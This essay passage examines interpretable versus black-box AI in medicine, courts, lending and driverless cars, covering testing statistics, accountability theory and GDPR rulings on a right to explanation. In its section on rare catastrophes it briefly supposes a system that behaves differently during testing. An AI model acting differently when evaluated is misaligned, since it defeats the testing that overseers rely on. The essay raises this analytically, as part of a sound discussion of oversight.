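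Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables, where each column, such as age or number of missed payments, means something by itself. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares COMPAS, the secret formula used in sentencing Eric Loomis, with three rules that a program learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

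Loan data gave a similar result. Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* describes a competition on the records of about 10,000 applicants, in which the most accurate black box was right 73% of the time and her team's readable model was right 73.8% of the time. Their model also had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.80 for the best black box on that measure. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. Readability does not guarantee good predictions, though. The entry that won first prize used only six questions and had an AUC of 0.62.

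Rudin and colleagues explain such ties by arguing that if a great many different formulas predict almost equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. Readable models also help people find mistakes in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results and correcting the records.

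A test on clean data will also miss mistakes people make when using the system. By Rudin's count, staff enter 137 factors by hand for each COMPAS survey. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in a survey is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. She reports that Glenn Rodriguez was refused parole because of a miscalculated score. If the score had come from a model with only three rules, he could have checked the calculation himself.

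Rudin's case is weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. She and her colleagues grant that neural networks currently have the advantage there, but argue that a network can be partly readable without losing accuracy. Her group built one for breast scans that compares a lump with examples from its training, uses the comparison to judge the lump's margin, and predicts from the margin whether the lump is malignant. Doctors can see whether the comparison is sensible, which a saliency map doesn't show them, but they still can't read how the network measures similarity. *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of AI in surgery, maintains that simple models fall short on images and live sensor data, which a robot surgeon would have to work from. Nobody has built a readable model that writes as well as a large language model.

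So Rudin has shown that many black boxes in courts and banks are unnecessary, but she has not shown that Hinton's AI surgeon would be. She suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists. That rule would count against COMPAS, but it would allow the AI surgeon until somebody built a readable one that also cured 90% of patients.

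People may also use a readable model badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions, some with their workings visible and some without. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But those who could see the workings were worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

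### An average over unlike patients

Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, answered Hinton on Twitter by asking about the 10% of patients whom the AI surgeon fails. If its training data contained too many white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black patients. Suppose the AI cures 95% of a group that makes up 80% of patients and 70% of everyone else, while the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups.

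| Patients | Number | Cured by the AI | Cured by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 760 | 640 |
| Minority | 200 | 140 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

The AI surgeon cures 90% of patients overall, as in Hinton's question. But a minority patient who chose it for that reason would lower her chance of a cure from 80% to 70%, so the second premise is false for her.

This is an objection to using a single average, and more testing can answer it. A hospital with these results by group could send the majority to the AI and the minority to the human, and would cure 920 patients in every thousand, more than either surgeon alone. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* recommends this kind of matching, and adds that the human 80% is itself an average over many teams, some of which may beat the machine. That figure may also hide a bias against the minority, who might then be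 better off with the AI. Testing can show all of this without anyone understanding the network.

But testers do need to know which groups to compare. With ten yes-or-no facts about each patient there are 1,024 combinations, so a trial of 10,000 people has about ten in each. Seven cures out of ten are compatible with a true cure rate from about 35% to 93%. The patients for whom the AI does badly may also share only something that nobody recorded, such as an unusual tumour shape or a scan from a particular machine. If testers search through many groups, some will look bad by chance. An engineer who knew what the network relied on would have a better idea of where to look, which is one of the more practical reasons for wanting an explanation.

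### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors already use treatments that nobody can fully explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts how the ethicist Alex John London compared such treatments to opaque AI in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though it remains uncertain why it works. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows how. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that it brings other benefits.

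The three philosophers reply that an accurate network may not make patients any healthier. Doctors may ignore or misunderstand an output they cannot interpret, and a less accurate system that they use well could do more good. This is a fair objection to a developer who offers only a diagnostic score, but not to Hinton, whose figures are cure rates. It also doesn't weaken the comparison with aspirin, because drug trials measure what happens to patients. London's argument is a good reason to accept an unexplained system that has been through trials of that kind, but not one whose makers have only compared its answers with a set of labelled scans. Most medical AI was in the latter position in 2019. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) wrote in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* that most studies comparing AI with clinicians had significant flaws and that few of the promising results had clinical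 validation.

Boris Babic and colleagues argued in Science in 2021 that what matters is how a system performs in the hands of the people who will use it. Mayo quotes them as calling post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" and urging regulators to put more emphasis on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

Mayo supports trials where feasible but does not take a side between explaining and testing. She asks whether a test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed a claim as false if the claim were false. A thousand easy operations are not a severe test of a surgeon. Likewise, an explanation method that could never have revealed a bias provides no evidence that a model is unbiased. Her example of a Duke University model for choosing chemotherapy suggests that readable models need severe tests too. Doctors used it on breast cancer patients before anyone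 had validated it. She says it was probably not a black box, but its developers had left out data that did not fit.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already puts performance ahead of mechanism and does not make manufacturers explain how a network reached each output. But it often asks for less evidence than Babic and colleagues want. It clears most AI devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a randomised trial. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a cleared device has the kind of evidence that exists for aspirin.

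### How many trials are enough

Testing is cheap when the outcome is common. A trial with 1,000 patients and 900 cures puts the true rate within about two percentage points of 90%. Rare failures take far more work. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

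(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, she needs about 47,000 in all.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Human drivers in the United States then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

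Companies have since driven a large part of that distance with passengers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published figures for 96 million miles up to June 2025. Its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 80% fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. These are the company's own comparisons, but American law requires it to report crashes to the government, so outsiders can check much of the count.

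This is good evidence about injuries, because human drivers injure people often enough for a large reduction to stand out, but it is weak evidence about deaths. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would have been involved in about one death over 96 million miles, so a car exactly as safe as a human driver could easily have a record of none or two. Concluding that the cars also save lives requires assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. This assumption about how crashes happen seems likely to be true, but the count of deaths cannot yet confirm it.

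### Where the statistics stop helping

The bound of 3/n holds only if the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. Engineers call a difference between them distribution shift. For example, no number of trials on the usual four inputs would distinguish the counting network from the difference network. Waymo's comparison covered ordinary streets, so the published record was of limited use for judging how safe passengers would be when the company began taking them on freeways in November 2025.

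The trials also have to be independent. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at the same time. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. An engineer can learn little about the risk of such a shared failure from millions of uneventful miles driven while the lights worked.

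Rare catastrophes are less of a problem for Hinton's argument than they may seem, as long as their size is limited. Suppose AI surgeons operate on 500 people a day and some hidden fault could kill all 500 at once. After a year without such a day, the 95% upper bound on its daily probability is 3/365, or about 0.8%. At that bound, the fault would kill an average of about four people a day, while the AI's higher cure rate would save about fifty, so a cautious regulator could accept the risk.

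If the fault could kill a million people, the same clean year would put the upper bound on average deaths at about 8,200 a day. A hundred clean years would lower it to 82, still more than the fifty lives saved. Test results alone therefore can't show within any useful time that the system would save more lives than it takes, and they are even less informative if it behaves differently during testing. Researchers who found the fault by examining the inside of the network would not have to wait for it to cause a disaster, but a search that finds nothing proves little.

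Strictly, 30,000 clean trials are evidence about only one set of weights, so a developer who retrains the network has to start testing again from zero. In practice, developers rerun a smaller set of tests and assume that a small change to the weights has small effects. That is usually reasonable, but it is an assumption about the inside of the network. Waymo's 96 million miles combine many versions of its software. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again for each one. How safe this is depends on whether the tests in the plan would catch a change that makes the device worse.

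A network's performance also depends on the system it is installed in. *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes a joke by Vicki Boykis, who works with data, about having to choose between an AI surgeon on an outdated server and one that runs on Excel. A cure rate from a trial describes the network together with the software, equipment and staff around it, and a hospital may later change any of these while the network's weights stay the same.

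### The asthma error

The best-known example of an error that people found by inspection is from a 1990s pneumonia project, in which a readable rule would have sent asthma patients home. It is a hard case for anyone who relies on test scores, because the mistake would have raised the score on an ordinary test. Suppose intensive care kept the death rate among asthma patients in the records to 5%, compared with 11% for the other patients. A network that predicts 5% for asthma patients is right about those records and about any held back for testing, since the same hospitals treated those patients in the same way. The prediction becomes dangerous only when a hospital uses it to decide who needs care.

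More records of the same kind would not have exposed the error. A randomised trial of the new policy could have, but only through deaths or near-deaths among the patients sent home. Reading one rule exposed it without harming anyone. The neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They now knew to correct for asthma, but they were more worried about similar errors that they could not see.

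In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had trained the networks in the original project, returned to the pneumonia data with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look at every curve. It was about as accurate as the best black-box methods they tried. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar patterns for patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain, who probably also got faster care. A doctor can correct such a curve by hand or remove it.

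Doctors recognised the asthma pattern as wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the records had contained an equally misleading pattern about something medicine did not yet understand, doctors could have read the curve and believed it, and only a trial would have corrected them.

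## Whether accountability requires explanation

The researchers on the 1990s pneumonia project decided not to use their neural networks on patients. If a hospital had used one anyway and sent home an asthma patient who then died, his family would have wanted somebody to answer for his death. Nobody could have found out why the network rated him as low risk. Whether somebody could still have answered for his death depends on what accountability is.

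### What accountability is

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and the forum it has to answer to, such as a court, a parliament or a manager. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, which is often favourable, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can still expose its mistakes and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information.

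Accountability differs from transparency, responsibility and liability, though people use the word loosely for all three. Transparency means information is available. A developer who publishes a model's weights is transparent, but is accountable only if somebody can demand answers about the model. Responsibility, in the moral sense, means deserving praise or blame, and a careless driver can deserve blame for an accident that nobody investigates. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept punishment, and it can arise without anyone judging how the liable person behaved.

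Bovens's definition obliges the actor to explain its own conduct. The hospital in the pneumonia case could do this without explaining what happened inside the network. It might tell a court that it had compared the network's predictions with old records but never asked how treatment had affected those records. This would reflect badly on the hospital, but it would explain the hospital's conduct.

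### The argument from opacity

The case for thinking that opacity rules out accountability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A forum can hold an actor to account only if it can judge the actor's conduct.
2. To judge the conduct, the forum must know why the harmful output occurred.
3. Nobody can know that about an opaque network.
4. So no forum can hold anyone to account for the harm.

Strict liability makes a person or company pay for certain harms however careful it was, so a court can impose consequences without judging conduct. By Bovens's definition this is liability and not accountability, so it is not a counterexample to premise 1. The distinction matters to victims too. A rich company can treat payments as a cost of doing business, and a family that receives a cheque may still not know whether anyone did something wrong. The argument's conclusion is still less alarming than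 it sounds, because a company that has to pay for all harmful outputs has a strong reason to prevent them, even if no court examines its conduct.

Premise 2 is much weaker, because a forum judges the conduct of the people who chose, tested, deployed and monitored the system. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 10,000 scans that each show a tumour. The network misses 300 of them, or 3%, which meets the hospital's standard. But it missed 245 of the 9,800 scans from the main scanner (2.5%) and 55 of the 200 from an older one (27.5%). If the network then misses a patient's tumour on the older scanner, a court can ask why the hospital never compared the two machines. The court doesn't need to know what about the older scanner's images makes the network miss more tumours.

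Still, the reason for the output is sometimes relevant. If the network missed this patient's tumour because of the tumour's unusual shape, it would have missed it on either scanner, and the hospital's careless testing did not cause the harm. Investigators could find out by scanning the patient again on the main machine, if the tumour has not changed. When no such experiment is possible, the court may be unable to connect the careless testing to the injury. It can still judge the testing, since an actor can be accountable for careless conduct that hurt nobody. If the hospital tested well and the court clears it, the hospital has still been accountable.

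Premise 3 is too strong, because a forum can often manage with a partial explanation. If an applicant suspects that a lender turned him down because of his name, somebody with access to the model can check by running his file again under a different name. But this works only if he already suspects the right cause. If the model rejected him because of his postcode, changing his name won't reveal that. When a harmful output surprises everyone and no one has a theory to test, premise 3 is often close to the truth, given that researchers who traced the workings of a language model got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts.

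The people who deployed the network usually knew beforehand that they could not explain its outputs. Deploying it anyway was a choice, and a forum can still ask them to defend it. The makers of Hinton's imaginary AI surgeon could point to its cure rate. It would be harder for a court to defend buying a secret scoring formula when three readable rules would have predicted about as well.

### The responsibility gap

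The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible is about control. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who was in control, because the operator can learn from it what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

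If a machine keeps learning in use, its operator cannot find out from a manual what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting itself to traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The operator gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for what such machines do. He thinks society must either stop using them, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

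The manufacturer could not have predicted that delay, but it could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. A company that can't predict its machine's behaviour can still limit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's claim as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. That is easier to accept than the claim that nobody is responsible. It also fits most of the networks in hospitals and banks, whose developers fix the weights after training and so can test the exact network they sell.

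Matthias grants in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if it failed to warn buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. But a forum would examine the decision to sell, and one of its first questions would be whether a safer system existed.

Another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, also counts against his argument. Its builders made it report cancer whenever the result was uncertain, so it misses fewer sick people but frightens some healthy ones. Matthias argues that it is unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, because he chose the less dangerous error and users knew the program's limits. The programmer could give a forum this good justification without explaining any of the program's outputs.

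Later philosophers have split Matthias's gap into several, including a gap in blame and a gap in officials' ability to answer to the public. His argument establishes at most the gap in blame. When everyone has taken proper care and a network still does harm, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but this was already true of other machines. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, society blames nobody and shares the loss, as it does with many accidents through taxes and insurance. Learning machines may make such cases more common.

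### Blame for the nearest operator

Matthias worries about harm for which nobody is responsible. In practice, people usually find somebody to blame, and Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that they often blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology's reputation.

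Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

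The operators made mistakes, but they had bad information. The designers had left the reading out of the control room. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident, and workers had instructions to take shortcuts when testing valves. The plant had no neural network, but it was opaque to its operators, who needed to know what it was doing and could not find out.

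Elish sees the same danger in driverless cars. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver was the one who might face charges of vehicular manslaughter.

Opacity can do harm without preventing accountability, by directing it at the wrong person. An operator who can't find out why a machine acted as it did will struggle to show that the fault was not hers. The designers and managers at Three Mile Island had plenty of control, and a forum that wanted to judge them needed to look beyond the operators in the control room.

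### Justification instead of explanation

If accountability concerns what people did, the law might do better to ask them to justify their decisions than to explain the network. Górski (2026) argues for this in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, using credit scoring as his example. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, however she reached her decision. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to do more than cite the score. It is of little use to tell an applicant that his age contributed 40% to a refusal. He needs to know why the bank was entitled to refuse him and what he can do about it.

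*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an agency's stated reason for a decision is consistent with the facts and the rules. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a language model to translate the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance scheme, into logical statements, then ran the program on 50 disputed cases from a public register of appeals. If a letter refused benefits because a household earned too much, but the file put its income below the limit, the program would flag the letter and identify the rule involved. A flag means that the stated reason fails, but the refusal could still be correct because the household might be ineligible for another reason. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the program caught violations in letters that looked reasonable to human readers. They describe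 interpretability as necessary for accountability, but their program does not examine the system that made the decision.

A check like this works well for food assistance because the rules largely determine who qualifies. A private lender has more discretion. If its policy allows but does not require it to refuse anyone with a missed payment, it can justify refusing one such applicant and accepting the next. Suppose it refuses 60 out of 100 applicants with foreign names and one missed payment, but only 20 out of 100 other applicants with the same record. Every refusal has a valid justification, so a program that checked the letters one by one would find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare the groups, or rerun files under different names, to find out whether an applicant's name affected the decision. That requires a partial explanation of the model's outputs, but not of its inner workings.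 Górski's proposal is therefore most convincing where the rules leave little discretion. A lender's justification needs to be backed by tests of this kind.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Hospitals and agencies that use opaque systems often leave the final decision to a person, in the hope that she can tell from an explanation when to overrule the system. If she can't, she may end up like the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a duty to catch errors but no good way to spot them.

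Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions and explanations affect diagnosis in a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six more patients with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, a kind of saliency map (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). One biased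 model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
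| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but this difference could be due to chance. Its interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have done nothing or may have undone more than half of the harm. They are very unlikely to have undone all of it, because even the favourable end of the interval for participants who saw them is a loss of 4.9 points. Taken at face value, the averages imply that advice without explanations improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a fifth of the predictions are biased in this way. With explanations, the threshold rises to about a third. A heatmap that highlights the bones helps only someone who asks why the model would rely on that region. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

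In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, and the model made these mistakes on unusual ones with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The experiments also suggest two approaches that might work better, both of which had participants paying more attention to the apartment itself. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Participants also corrected the model better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing its prediction.

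More recent experiments on explanations are mostly discouraging, at least in medical imaging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and that adding explanations did not significantly improve it further. The explanations did raise trust and confidence, which has drawbacks as well as benefits when a clinician's job is to catch errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the further gain was not significant. Only eight of the studies in the review had a low risk of bias.

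Some studies, however, have found that explanations help. In Senoner's 2024 study, radiologists looking for lung lesions overruled the system's errors more often when they had saliency maps. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also found a benefit, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

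One reason for the weak effects may be that people don't read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not look at every explanation in detail, as the researchers had assumed they would. A busy doctor has even less time than a volunteer in an experiment, and so may be less likely to read them.

Showing people evidence seems more promising than showing them the system's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker, on examples where the AI was unsure. When they saw only search results and the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on the examples it got right. On those it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from the 61.5% they scored without help. Other forms of help made people rely on the AI too much. *Toward Human-AI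 Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers helped people on the 46 questions it got right but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong, where they adopted its mistakes more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

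People can check a quotation against its source, whereas a heatmap only shows which parts of the input influenced the model's output. An institution that wants people to catch errors should therefore give them evidence, time to weigh it and a chance to form their own view first. It should also measure how often they catch wrong outputs, because these experiments don't justify assuming that they will.

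### An unexplained alert

Suppose hospital software warns a doctor that a patient who looks well is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but gives no reason. If she treats him, he may have a severe reaction to a drug he didn't need, but if she overrides the alert, he may die of untreated sepsis.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, thinks doctors should act on a black-box system's conclusion only if they can confirm it independently or the patient's situation is desperate. He argues that a patient who cannot get an explanation is less able to choose a treatment and less likely to persevere with it. Chan thinks a doctor who still disagrees with the software after asking a colleague may follow her own judgement, or tell the patient about the disagreement and let him decide.

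In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus that medical AI has to be explainable. They object that many arguments for explainability assume an unexplained tool decides alone, even when a doctor is using it. The doctor can still compare her patient with the people in the tool's training data, for instance, much as she would check whether a drug trial included patients like hers.

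Whether she should follow the alert depends largely on how often it has been right. Suppose prompt treatment saves one in five patients when the alert is right and seriously harms one in a hundred when it is wrong. If the alert is right one time in ten, treating 1,000 flagged patients saves 20 lives and seriously harms nine people. Chan's rule would then lead to avoidable deaths whenever doctors could not confirm the alert in time. But if the alert is right only one time in a hundred for patients who look well, treating 1,000 of them saves two and seriously harms about ten, so it would be better to order a blood test and watch the patient closely. If the doctor knows how often the alert is right for patients like hers, she can justify either course to the patient and to a forum without knowing what triggered the alert.

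An inquiry can therefore fairly ask the doctor whether she examined the patient, whether she considered the alert's track record, and what she wrote down at the time. It would be unfair to ask her why the software raised the alarm, or to judge her by the outcome alone. If the alert is right one time in a hundred for patients like this one, she will be right to override it 99 times for every time she is wrong, but an inquiry will probably hear only about the time she was wrong.

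The hospital is accountable for whether the doctor had that figure. A single success rate for all patients would have misled her about a patient who looked well, and only the hospital or the developer could have broken that rate down. The hospital should also have to say how many alerts it sends her in a shift, how long she has for each, and what happens to doctors who override them. If she gets forty alerts a shift and her managers reprimand her for every override, she has little real power to reject one, and the hospital has left her to take the blame in its place.

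The developer knows things that neither of them can find out, such as which patients were missing from the training data and where the software did badly in testing. It has to answer for what it told the hospital about these gaps and weaknesses, and for whether it kept the exact version of the model and the patient's data, since without them nobody can rerun the alert with one detail changed.

All three may have done their work well, and the software may have failed because of a pattern in the patient's blood results that no reasonable test would have found. In that case none of them deserves blame, and the remaining question is who should bear the cost. But once an investigation has found the pattern, the developer and the hospital know about it and will be accountable for what happens to the next patient who has it.

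## The legal right to reasons for an automated decision

If a bank turns down an applicant, several laws in Europe and the United States entitle her to reasons, even without an inquiry. Some deal specifically with automated decisions. The laws differ in how much she must be told and in how easily a company that uses an opaque network can comply.

### What reasons are for

Reasons help a person understand a decision, contest it and get mistakes corrected. They also restrain whoever decides, because an official who must write down a reason has to find one that would survive a challenge. These purposes call for different information. To correct a mistake, a loan applicant needs to know which facts about her the lender used. If the facts are right but she thinks the decision is wrong, she also needs to know how they affected it. Reasons restrain decision-makers best when somebody compares them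 across many cases, which a single applicant can't do.

Public agencies have long had to give reasons for their decisions. The US Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that a state must tell people why it plans to stop their welfare payments, and give them a hearing, before the payments stop. In California's food assistance program, the county sends a letter called a Notice of Action. This letter is often the only publicly visible justification for a decision, according to Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla.

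*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when people aren't given reasons for a decision. The Dutch tax authorities used an opaque model to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities told flagged families to repay their benefits. Families told that their nationality had counted against them would have had an obvious objection.

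### The dispute over the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how their data are processed.

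Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. That phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides courts but creates no rights by itself. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would create a right to explanation, but Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting such a right in the binding text but left it in the recital. They also noted that the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" appear in Articles 13 and 14, which apply when an organisation collects data, before it has decided anything. The words could therefore only entitle people to a general description of the system.

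Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in the same year that information is meaningful only if it lets a person exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A general description of a credit model would rarely be enough. The disagreement mattered for opaque networks because a company can describe in general terms how it built and trained a network without being able to say why it refused one applicant.

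### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

A court must settle who owes an explanation before it can say what the explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, addressed this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

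If that were right, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because, as the CJEU noted, lenders generally don't have the information. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions, subject to the exceptions, whether or not anyone invokes it.

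The duty to explain falls on the company that knows how the score was calculated, but whether the duty applies depends on how the lender uses the score. If a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence and often overrules it, the score may not count as a decision under Article 22, and the applicant may lose her right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

### What the 2025 judgment requires

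In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked for the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it disclosed showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough, but Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

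The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. He said she needed the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, he also wanted the company to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

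The CJEU, however, held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism worked and of its result, because a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. A lender therefore could not comply simply by giving an applicant all of its network's weights.

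A controller also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is too complicated. The CJEU added that the Vienna court could accept a much simpler explanation than the system's full method, such as telling CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Without that option, the rule could have ruled out neural networks altogether, since nobody can put the full method of a large one into plain language. A company can find out how different data would change the result without understanding its network, by altering the data and running the network again. If a file has 40 items, trying one alternative value for each takes 40 runs, and trying every pair takes 780 more.

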